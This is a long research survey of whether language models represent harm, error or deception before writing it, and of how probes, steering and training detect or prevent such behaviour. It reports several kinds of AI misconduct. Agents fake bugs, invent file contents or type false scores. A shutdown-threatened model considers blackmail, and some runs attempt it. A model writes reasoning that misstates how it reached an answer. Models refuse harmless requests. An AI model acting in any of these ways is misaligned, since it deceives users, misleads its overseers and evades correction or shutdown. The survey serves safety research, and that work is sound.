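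But when the researchers inserted the formatting that normally opens the model's turn, the hidden states at those tokens separated the two groups increasingly well, and the probes reached more than 99.5% accuracy. Safety training has taught models to decide whether to refuse at exactly these tokens. Inserting them again seems to make the model combine the evidence so far, including its own words, and assess it as it would a new request.

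Zhang and colleagues turned this into two safeguards that don't change the model's weights. In one, the software copies the answer so far about every 100 tokens, inserts the formatting into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the refusal replaces the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the answer continues. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The other safeguard only runs the probe and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. In the open models, it caught nearly all harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens into the answer, and it rarely interrupted harmless ones.

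Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, seem to contradict this. In Llama 2 7B, their probe identified harmful requests with over 98% accuracy at the end of the request, but did little better than chance once the model had been made to start complying. They conclude that the model stops recognizing the harm. But they trained the probe only on states from the end of the request, so it may not work on states from later positions. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes at the same positions where they used them. Both papers found that the most recently written token is a poor place to look for this information, but Zhang and colleagues showed that it can still be recovered.

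Training can also teach the model itself to stop partway through a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on answers that had already gone wrong, with a penalty that grew with every further harmful token, so the reward was highest when the model turned back at once. On their tests, the share of bad starts that led to harmful answers fell from 27.1% to zero in Llama 2 7B and from 51.2% to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. Lyu and colleagues propose training on the harmful continuation that the model is currently most likely to keep up, wherever it occurs in the answer.

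Chua and colleagues instead tie recognition directly to refusal. On harmful requests, their training adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref measure how well the hidden states line up with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level both should reach. They apply it at the end of the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It cut the average success rate of disguised requests to between a quarter and a fifth of its original level in both models.

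None of these methods requires the model to predict what it will write. They work because judging existing text is easier than predicting future text. When harm builds up over a long answer, checking the text as it is written can be nearly as good as predicting the harm. The harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues used averaged more than 3,500 tokens, so a check that stops an answer of average length after 100 tokens withholds about 97% of it.

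If the harm lies in a single fact, the same check may come too late. Haiku refused after writing a sentence that already contained part of what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize separate guard models that review an answer only once it is complete, when the user may already have read it.

Developers can avoid this by holding back each stretch of text until it has passed a check, which slows the reply but keeps the user from seeing the harmful part. The user then gets a refusal or half an answer, whereas a model that had predicted the problem might have written something safe and useful from the start. Holding text back also doesn't help with a command that has to run before the model can continue.

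## Honesty: does a model know in advance that it will be wrong or misleading?

A model can refuse a harmful request by judging the request alone, but whether an answer is honest also depends on the facts and on what the model goes on to write. The reason an answer would be false determines how much of this the model would have to foresee.

Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure wrestler. If the model has learned nothing about him, it only needs to recognize this as it reads his name, and it can say it doesn't know without representing any answer. If it learned a wrong year from its training text, it can warn the user only if it has some estimate of how reliable its answer will be. If it learned the right year but the prompt gives it a reason to write another, the model should contain the information that the answer is false by the time it writes that year, and may contain it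 earlier. Only this last case is misleading on purpose, in the limited sense that the model represents the truth and writes something else because of an instruction or an incentive.

### A name the model recognises

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sportsman.

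Haiku apologises by default, rather than because it detects a gap in its knowledge. The chat format activates features for "can't answer", and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku writes "Basketball".

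When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit probably explains only part of the behaviour.

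The circuit can also fail. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, it apologised instead of naming a paper. On the Karpathy question, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Recognising the name was enough to override Haiku's default of declining, even though it had no reliable answer. The circuit responds to how familiar the name is, not to the accuracy of the answer, which Haiku has not yet written.

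Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it,

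or the reverse for features that mark unknown entities. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. One responds to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Steering with the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they changed. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response, much as safety training seems to connect the recognition of harm to refusal.

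An error like the one about Karpathy may be hard to detect from a model's hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares false answers with no basis in what the model has learned to false answers based on a strong association, such as the one between Karpathy and deep learning. The model produces the second kind in much the same way as it recalls correct facts. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

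### Will the answer be right?

Dong and colleagues' probes for correct answers did better than chance, but they published no exact scores. *No Answer Needed* gives scores for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took each model's hidden state at the last token of a question, let the model answer and marked the answer. Their probe is a single direction:

w = mean hidden state before correct answers − mean hidden state before wrong answers.

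The further a question's hidden state lies along w, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly. The researchers tested this using AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right lies further along w than one it gets wrong. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

They found w using general trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects. They compared it with the model's own stated confidence and with a predictor, also trained on trivia, that sees only the text of the question. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model.

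| Test questions | Hidden states | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe transferred to new factual subjects much better than the text-only predictor did, so it relies on more than the wording of trivia questions. In the other five models, the probe scored 0.73 to 0.88 on cities and 0.68 to 0.83 on birth years. But on trivia, the text-only predictor scored higher than the probe in all five. When the training and test questions are alike, the question text may contain most of what the probe detects.

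The probe was useless on word problems, but one trained on word problems did reasonably well on them. Hidden states before the answer therefore do contain information about whether the model will get a maths problem right, but it lies along a different direction from the one the first probe found. This makes it unlikely that the models have one general signal that predicts errors.

The trivia direction looks more like a measure of familiarity. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" scored lowest. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year it missed by ten years. A famous name seems to raise the score even when the model has the date wrong, and a familiar name also misled Haiku in its answer about Karpathy.

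### The question or the model?

If such probes mainly detect how hard a question is, a different model's hidden states should predict a model's success just as well as its own do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In maths, another model's hidden states predicted success about as well as the model's own. On factual questions, the same was true for two of the three models.

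That result could still hide some self-knowledge, because the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong. On factual questions, Gemma and Llama were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success would therefore predict Llama's correctly about 80% of the time, with no information about Llama. To remove this advantage, the researchers also scored the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

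On these questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions than the best outside probe in all nine factual comparisons. The gain was small, roughly 5% of the distance between that probe's score and a perfect score. It first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and then grew, as we would expect if it came from retrieving a fact that only one of the models had learned. There was no gain in maths. So most of the signal is about the question, and a small part is about what this particular model has stored.

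Difficulty for a model differs somewhat from difficulty for people, though. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the hidden states before the answer predicted those ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. Probes predicted the model's own success rate less accurately, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64, but these predictions were a better guide to the model's failures than the human ratings.

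The correlation with the model's own success fell as the model reasoned for longer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.40 at the highest. The correlation for a predictor that saw only the words of the problem fell by about as much, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the outcomes may simply have become harder to predict because the model failed less often. With longer reasoning, the outcome may also depend more on reasoning the model has not yet written.

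Comparing several runs on the same question removes difficulty more cleanly. The runs share the same hidden states at the end of the prompt, so any signal that separates successes from failures must come from text the model has already written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied this test to Ouro, a model that passes its text through the same layers several times. On a logic task, the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty. The first tokens of the reasoning predicted more, even with the question held fixed. A later test on another version of Ouro was inconclusive. The probe ranked the correct run above the incorrect one in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval of 46% to 67%.

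More information about errors is available after the model has answered. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that hidden states just after an answer predicted which errors the model could correct, but the model's stated confidence did not. Because this signal comes after the answer, it can help a model revise a wrong answer but not avoid giving one.

### Lie detectors mostly read finished lies

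Deception is a different problem, because the model may have the correct answer and not give it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on scenarios, such as insider trading, in which models deceived without being told to. Probes of this kind have often scored well, especially on larger models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) reports accuracy no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason.

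But these scores are weak evidence of foresight, because most such probes read hidden states while the model is writing the statement or after it has finished. *Did you lie?* (2026) applies its probe at the latest point, on the model's yes-or-no reply to a follow-up question about whether its last message was a lie.

The probes may not be detecting lies either. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt eight earlier detectors, including several by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In one test, a model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The researchers supplied either the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", or a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". On questions like this, all the earlier probes scored below chance on Llama 3.3 70B, except one that gave inverted results throughout. The others tended to rate the false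 answer in the right brackets as more honest than the true answer in the wrong ones.

One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, had an AUROC of 0.17 here. A model that lies when told to is also breaking its usual training to be honest, so a probe trained on such lies can easily learn to detect disobedience. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe, also a detector for finished statements, on examples in which following the instruction meant stating a falsehood. It scored 1.00 on the bracket test, which it was built to pass, and 0.98 on a separate test in which the model played a character such as a flat-earther and the researchers supplied true and false replies.

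### Before the lie

When a prompt asks a model to lie, the false answer can appear in the model's hidden states before the model writes it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) converted a model's intermediate hidden states into word predictions. At the formatting tokens between the question and the answer, the predictions from the middle and later layers included false answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The model seems to work on the lie before writing it, but only by a few tokens.

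When the model isn't told to lie, the early signal nearly disappears. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact, a situation in which hiding that fact would be useful, and a question about it. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would deceive only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.60). A probe on the tokens of the answer reached 0.98. But by then the text contained both the true fact and the false statement, so the second probe may have detected a contradiction between them.

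Other detectors do much worse on unprompted deception. Those in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) scored 0.90 to 1.00 on lies that followed an instruction and 0.53 to 0.72 on those that didn't.

Before a model answers, there may often be no decision to detect. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which the user ends by asking the model which number it chose at the start. If several games are identical up to that question but the answers differ, the difference comes from the random choice of a token, not from a different secret number in each game.

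Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured when four reasoning models become likely to deceive. They used five settings in which deception pays, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They kept the first k sentences of a model's reasoning, sampled 50 continuations and calculated

p(k) = number of deceptive continuations / 50.

They counted a rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next as a commitment to deceive. On average, the first such rise came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Human readers usually found the outcome unclear just before that sentence and predicted deception after reading it.

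Two features of the design limit this result. The researchers used only situations where the model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't, so the result doesn't cover prompts that always lead to deception. In one setting, where the model guides someone through a maze and earns money for each instruction, they counted every move off the shortest path as deceptive, so some of those moves may have been navigation mistakes. Also, only 16% to 58% of the deceptive examples contained a rise of that size.

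Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for early signs of deception over a longer stretch. They used Qwen3-14B as an agent, a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools and reading the results. Each task had an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or cover it up, for example by inventing the file's contents. The researchers trained detectors that predicted which it would do from its hidden states before the first step.

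These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.89, and still reached 0.90 when they ignored the last seven steps before that point. Counting from the start of the task, the average score was 0.51 after one step and 0.80 after ten. The information may have been present after one step but gone undetected, because the researchers had not trained the detectors on such short stretches. The higher later scores don't prove that the agent had a hidden plan, because after ten steps an agent looking for a way round a missing file may have made this obvious in its written steps. Only a baseline that reads those steps could show how much the hidden states add.

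A motive being present in advance also doesn't show which answers it will affect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. A feature for these flaws was active before the model answered in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about the task, one of its habits, from about 48% to 12%. The features helped cause the behaviour, but a feature that is active in every chat can't be used to predict when the behaviour will occur.

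### Working backwards from "4"

Planning can also make a model less honest. When Haiku wrote a couplet, it chose the rhyme first and wrote a line that led up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found that it could likewise start from an answer the user suggested and write reasoning that led up to it.

They gave Haiku a problem that required it to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine without tools. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's written solution gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the feature circuit, it got this number by taking the 4 from the user's remark and undoing the multiplication that was to follow:

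4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

The true cosine is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. Haiku worked out its cosine from the answer, although its written working presents the answer as following from the cosine. This is backward planning in the sense that a later result determined an earlier step, though the prompt supplied that result. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made Haiku less likely to write 0.8.

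When the researchers then varied the suggested answer, Haiku's steps consistently arrived at whatever number the user had named. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, it always reached the correct result whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. Someone without access to hidden states can therefore tell which of these processes produced a solution by changing the suggestion, but not by reading a single written solution.

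Haiku's reasoning was unreliable even when the user didn't suggest an answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation in its circuit. The graphs could have missed a calculation, and they don't explain why Haiku paid attention to the user's number in the other case. Both examples are artificial, and the researchers had a good idea beforehand of what they would find.

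Asking the model for its reasons afterwards may not help. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out that by then the choice is already part of the text. The model can then produce an explanation that fits the choice but had no part in causing it.

### From a signal to an honest answer

A model can hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one set of probes to find the correct option in models' hidden states and another to predict which option the models would choose. The first set found the correct option more often than the models did, and the second often predicted the models' choices with over 90% accuracy. Some of the first set's advantage may come from being trained on correct answers to similar questions, which could teach the probes things the models don't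 use.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated made-up names from real ones without error. Yet steering along the probe's direction barely changed what the models wrote, and could make them invent more. Steering along another direction made them decline to answer, but that direction detected made-up names poorly.

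Many directions can separate known names from unknown ones, but only some of them affect the answer. This may be why the result above seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, whose "unknown" feature could both detect unknown names and steer the answer. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the one that controls declining raised the share of new questions a model declined to answer from 13% to 60%.

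The best position for detecting deception may also differ from the best position for preventing it. In Luikham's experiments, the most effective steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the probes had found almost no sign of deception. Steering with these vectors made 86% to 97% of the answers that had contained a fabrication honest, compared with 35% for random vectors, though there were few such answers. Successful steering with vectors from a given position is therefore poor evidence that the model had already planned to deceive at that position.

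Merrill and Srivastava report that patching fewer than 10% of a model's attention heads suppressed commitments to deceive, even in settings they had not used to choose the heads. Ordinary chat training already prevents some wrong answers to questions about unknown people. It replaced Haiku's answer "Pickleball" with an apology by linking unfamiliar names to declining to answer, which doesn't require the model to foresee its answer. The Karpathy error remained because a link of that kind can't help when the name is familiar but the answer is wrong.

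When the detector predicted that their tool-using agent would deceive, Li and colleagues steered the agent's hidden states towards those of honest runs. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 became honest, and the share of deceptive runs in the whole test fell from 50% to 27%. The detector had also flagged 48 runs that would have been honest, and steering made 13 of those deceptive.

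## Long answers and actions: can a model foresee harm far ahead?

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company server. At step 3 it copies some old invoices into a folder called "archive", and at step 4 it deletes the originals because there is now a copy. Twenty steps later it finds that "archive" is the largest folder left, mistakes it for a spare backup and deletes it. The agent has now deleted both copies of the invoices, although each step looks reasonable on its own.

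The agent could have avoided this without foresight by rereading its earlier steps before the last deletion. Rereading would not help if the irreversible step came first. For example, the agent might email every customer a date for a move to new software, then discover ten steps later that the move can't work.

### From eight tokens to several thousand

The longest-range causal evidence of planning in a language model covers about eight tokens, in rhyming couplets. The harmful answers Zhang and colleagues used to test refusals averaged more than 3,500 tokens, over 400 times as long, and an agent's run can be even longer.

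The experiments that produced the eight-token figure used short texts, so it isn't a measured limit. But attempts to detect planning further ahead have found little. *Internal Planning in Language Models* describes probes trained to predict later tokens in strings from a formal grammar, with a separate two-layer network for each distance. Each probe received the prompt's hidden states from all layers and positions, yet the results on long-range planning were inconclusive. The paper adds that a powerful probe can learn to compute the later token on its own, so even a good score would not show that the model had computed it.

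To avoid harm, though, a model needs only a rough idea of how its answer will turn out, and that idea might be readable much earlier than the exact words.

### Forecasts from the end of the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to write an explanation and then choose an answer. A linear probe read one hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicted the choice. The researchers let the probe decide only when it was confident enough. On a separate set of examples, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold q at which

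(correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9.

Below that threshold, the model wrote its explanation as usual. Across 27 datasets of classification questions, this method cut computation by 65% on average and never reduced accuracy by more than 1.4%. So for many of these questions, the explanation made no difference to the answer.

The same method gave early warnings of some other behaviours. When the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, the probe made a confident prediction about whether it would refuse in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were right. On two datasets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, the probe was confident in only 15% and 44% of cases about whether the model would decline to answer. It could rarely predict whether the model would break a required output format, and it was little better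 than chance at predicting wrong multiple-choice answers.

Ashok and May compare their probes with chance, not with a prompt-only baseline. This matters most for the refusals, because a program that only recognised malicious requests might have done about as well as the probes.

The probes were slightly less accurate on longer outputs (a correlation of −0.06). This effect is very weak, but we can't infer much from it about answers of several thousand tokens. The paper's example explanation is two sentences long.

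### Fifty sentences before the answer

Reasoning models write far more before they answer, which makes them a better test of whether a model can foresee harm far ahead. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their developers had trained these models to reason about maths and science without further safety training, and the models often complied with the requests.

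The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer from there. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe (a refusal) or unsafe. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at the end of the last sentence. For comparison, other predictors used the text of the reasoning. The table shows F1 scores for recognising safe answers, where 100 is perfect, for one 7-billion-parameter model with up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

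| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the average rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained on the same task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Detector of harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe on hidden states | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

This result is stronger than those of most probing studies because the probe outperformed predictors that could read everything the model had written. It also outperformed seven graduate students on a smaller test. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as length.

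The researchers then tested how early the signal appears, using up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. After 30 to 40 sentences, probes predicted the safety of an answer 50 sentences later with an F1 score of 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the score for answers that far ahead was only 35 to 40.

Fifty sentences is a much longer horizon than in the couplet experiments, but the probes may not be detecting foresight. Chan and colleagues also tried probes trained only to predict what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. These predicted the later answer even better than probes trained to look ahead. The probes could therefore be detecting the answer the model already leans toward, which then mostly stays the same. Part of that leaning comes from the request itself, since these probes already scored about 50 before any reasoning.

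The probe's task is also easier than the one in the server example. Every request in the study was openly harmful, and the probe only had to predict whether the model would comply. A probe that can predict compliance with a request to smuggle drugs might not detect that a harmless-looking plan will go wrong.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites newer probes by Boppana and colleagues that detect a model's final answer well before it appears in the reasoning. Xu et al. found no reliable early signal on problems with several parts, but the results may differ because the studies used different problems.

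The forecasting paper is about predicting how a model would behave over many runs. For the script that deletes needed files in one out of ten runs, a useful forecast would be a 10% risk. Measuring this risk directly takes dozens to hundreds of runs for each input, so the paper trains a separate forecaster on the results of repeated runs. The forecaster then estimates from a single run how consistent the model's behaviour is and how much that behaviour would change with the input.

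### Plans on paper

A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to keep its whole plan in its hidden states. Before it touches the server, the agent could write "After step 4 the archive will hold the only copy, so it must stay." That sentence remains available through attention, so the agent only has to look it up at step 24. The model can also check and revise its written reasoning, whereas it can't change any part of the final answer that the user has already received.

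In the path-finding experiments, models did much better when they could write the path backwards or write down a goal first, because this replaced one long hidden computation with several short ones.

Writing a plan may not prevent harm, because the model can miss the relevant consequence or fail to act on what it has written. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model writes in its reasoning that the requested task is illegal and that it should not respond, then gives the instructions anyway. Written reasoning can also misstate how the model reached its answer, as when Haiku worked backwards from a user's "4".

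Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about safety principles before it answers. Developers give the model written principles and train it on answers produced with them, so that it can recall the relevant ones in its reasoning. The model can use this reasoning to consider where an answer would lead, but it can also apply a rule about forbidden topics without considering any consequences.

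### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by writing 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background could sound alarming or innocent, and the answer to the question could be dangerous or harmless. The informative requests are those where the background doesn't match the danger of the answer. A model that judges by the background will answer a dangerous question that sounds innocent and refuse a harmless one that sounds alarming.

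All twelve models tested made both mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B answered 22% of the dangerous questions that had an innocent background and refused 43% of the harmless ones that had an alarming background. Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, answered 69% of the dangerous questions and refused 18% of the harmless ones.

Wu and colleagues call this "consequence-blindness", which slightly overstates the problem. A model that relied only on the background would make both mistakes every time, and a model that guessed at random would have error rates that add up to 100%. In the twelve models, the two rates add up to between 58% and 92%, so all of them responded to the question itself to some degree.

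The researchers also say that reasoning models do worse because they refuse too much, but this fits only some of the models tested. In one pair of Qwen3 models, the reasoning version refused 57% of the harmless questions and the ordinary version 38%. But the three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer than 10% of the harmless questions and answered 68% to 84% of the dangerous ones.

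They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasoned in writing about the consequences of a request before answering. To find out what the reasoning contributed, they compared this with two other kinds of training on the same requests. The table shows the error rate on requests where background and outcome disagree.

| Training | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
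|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 26.0 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7 | 53.2 |

Any safety training produced most of the drop in dangerous answers. Reasoning mainly limited the rise in needless refusals, and reasoning about consequences improved on ordinary safety reasoning by only two or three percentage points. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. On another set of harmless requests with alarming words, the newly trained Qwen model complied slightly more often than the original (70.6% compared with 65.6%), so the effect on needless refusals depends on the test.

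The researchers also trained a linear probe only on requests where background and outcome agreed, then tested it on requests where they disagreed. Surprisingly, the probe separated dangerous from harmless outcomes almost perfectly in the middle layers, though its accuracy fell in the later layers. The model apparently held information about the outcome that its decision didn't reflect, much like the models that could detect made-up names but answered questions about them anyway.

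A careful reader could infer even this outcome from the question. The server agent's instructions contained no dangerous question, and the harm came from how its own steps combined. Testing that kind of foresight would require tasks where the request is harmless and only some ways of carrying it out do damage.

### Words a model is ready to use

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a tool that can show some of what a model is considering before it writes anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a hidden state at position t affects the last layer at that position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

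J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer k, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a hidden state by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the hidden state would, in an average context, make the model more likely to write now or later. The model may never write them in the current text. The researchers can also swap one word's direction for another's without changing the rest of the hidden state. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

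They also applied this to a new couplet, rather than a famous one, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is backward planning. But that word comes immediately before the rhyme, and the researchers made the swap at every position, so the experiment doesn't show that the plan shaped the line from its start.

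The lens also suggests that a model can keep little in this form at any one position. About 25 word directions were active above chance at each position. When Sonnet read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were related, many more were present at once, apparently because the model represented their shared category. A detailed plan for twenty separate steps would be hard to hold at one position, although attention can still retrieve what earlier positions stored.

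Writing out its steps seems to let a model store results in the text that it would otherwise have to keep in its hidden states. The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet then did much worse at school maths problems when it had to answer directly, but its performance fell considerably less when it could write out its steps.

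### Blackmail before the first word

The same paper has some of the best evidence on what a model considers before it acts. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair, then that he plans to shut Sonnet down that day. While Sonnet read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of the word "blackmail", and later "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". Just before Sonnet's turn to write, the words it showed included "leverage" and "threatening".

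Yet Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words could reflect an option it rejected, or just its understanding of a story in which blackmail is an obvious possibility. They pointed to a topic relevant to the model's situation but would have predicted its behaviour poorly.

Other words in the list, such as "fake" and "fictional", suggested that Sonnet recognised the scenario as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most runs it still declined and gave ethical reasons. So this representation affected the model's actions, and the model's good behaviour depended partly on believing that the scenario was a test, which it would not believe in real use.

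They also examined transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 working as an agent. In one, the model had to find a bug in an operating system's code, failed, and decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed false figures into a score file. These are hand-picked examples, and the warning comes at the moment of the decision or during the act. That could be early enough to stop a command before it runs, but it isn't evidence that the model foresaw the result many steps earlier.

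One transcript shows why lens readings need cautious interpretation. The lens showed "hiding" before a tool returned a wrong output, which Opus 4.6 then silently replaced with the correct value. The model could not have known about the error when the word appeared, so the word is not evidence of a plan to conceal it. The researchers attribute the word to instructions that described tool calls as private.

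### Reflections the model never writes

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method. If a model reasons silently with words it is ready to say, training it to say certain things when asked might also change how it reasons when it isn't asked. They took unfinished agent tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They trained the model only on these reflections, not on its actions.

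Nobody asked the model to reflect in these tests, and it wrote no reflections. In one test, the model had to write a progress report in each of 27 agent transcripts where the agent had already faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 (admits the fake) to 1 (presents it as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. In a second test, the model had hidden instructions to mislead users, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing such directions raised that score to 0.23.

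Deliberative alignment lets a model write down its principles before it answers. Here the principles influenced the model without being written down, and the removal experiment shows that much of their effect came through the hidden states. But in the first test the harm had already happened, so to report honestly the model had to recognise a fake, not foresee one. In the second test, the instructions already contained the deceptive purpose.

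### Aims that need no long plan

Hidden reasoning is no easier to observe when it improves a model's behaviour than when it makes it worse. Earlier researchers induced models to scheme, or work towards secret goals, and caught the scheming by reading the models' written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen worry about hidden planning because it would leave nothing to read. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and call the ability "nascent", but they still recommend monitoring it as models grow because it improves with scale.

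The short planning horizons found so far are only partly reassuring. A model that can't hold a plan for twenty steps in its hidden states can't foresee harm twenty steps away or secretly plan it. But it could still pursue a hidden aim by favouring whatever serves that aim at each step. Saving the invoices at step 4 requires more foresight, because the agent has to represent one particular event at step 24.

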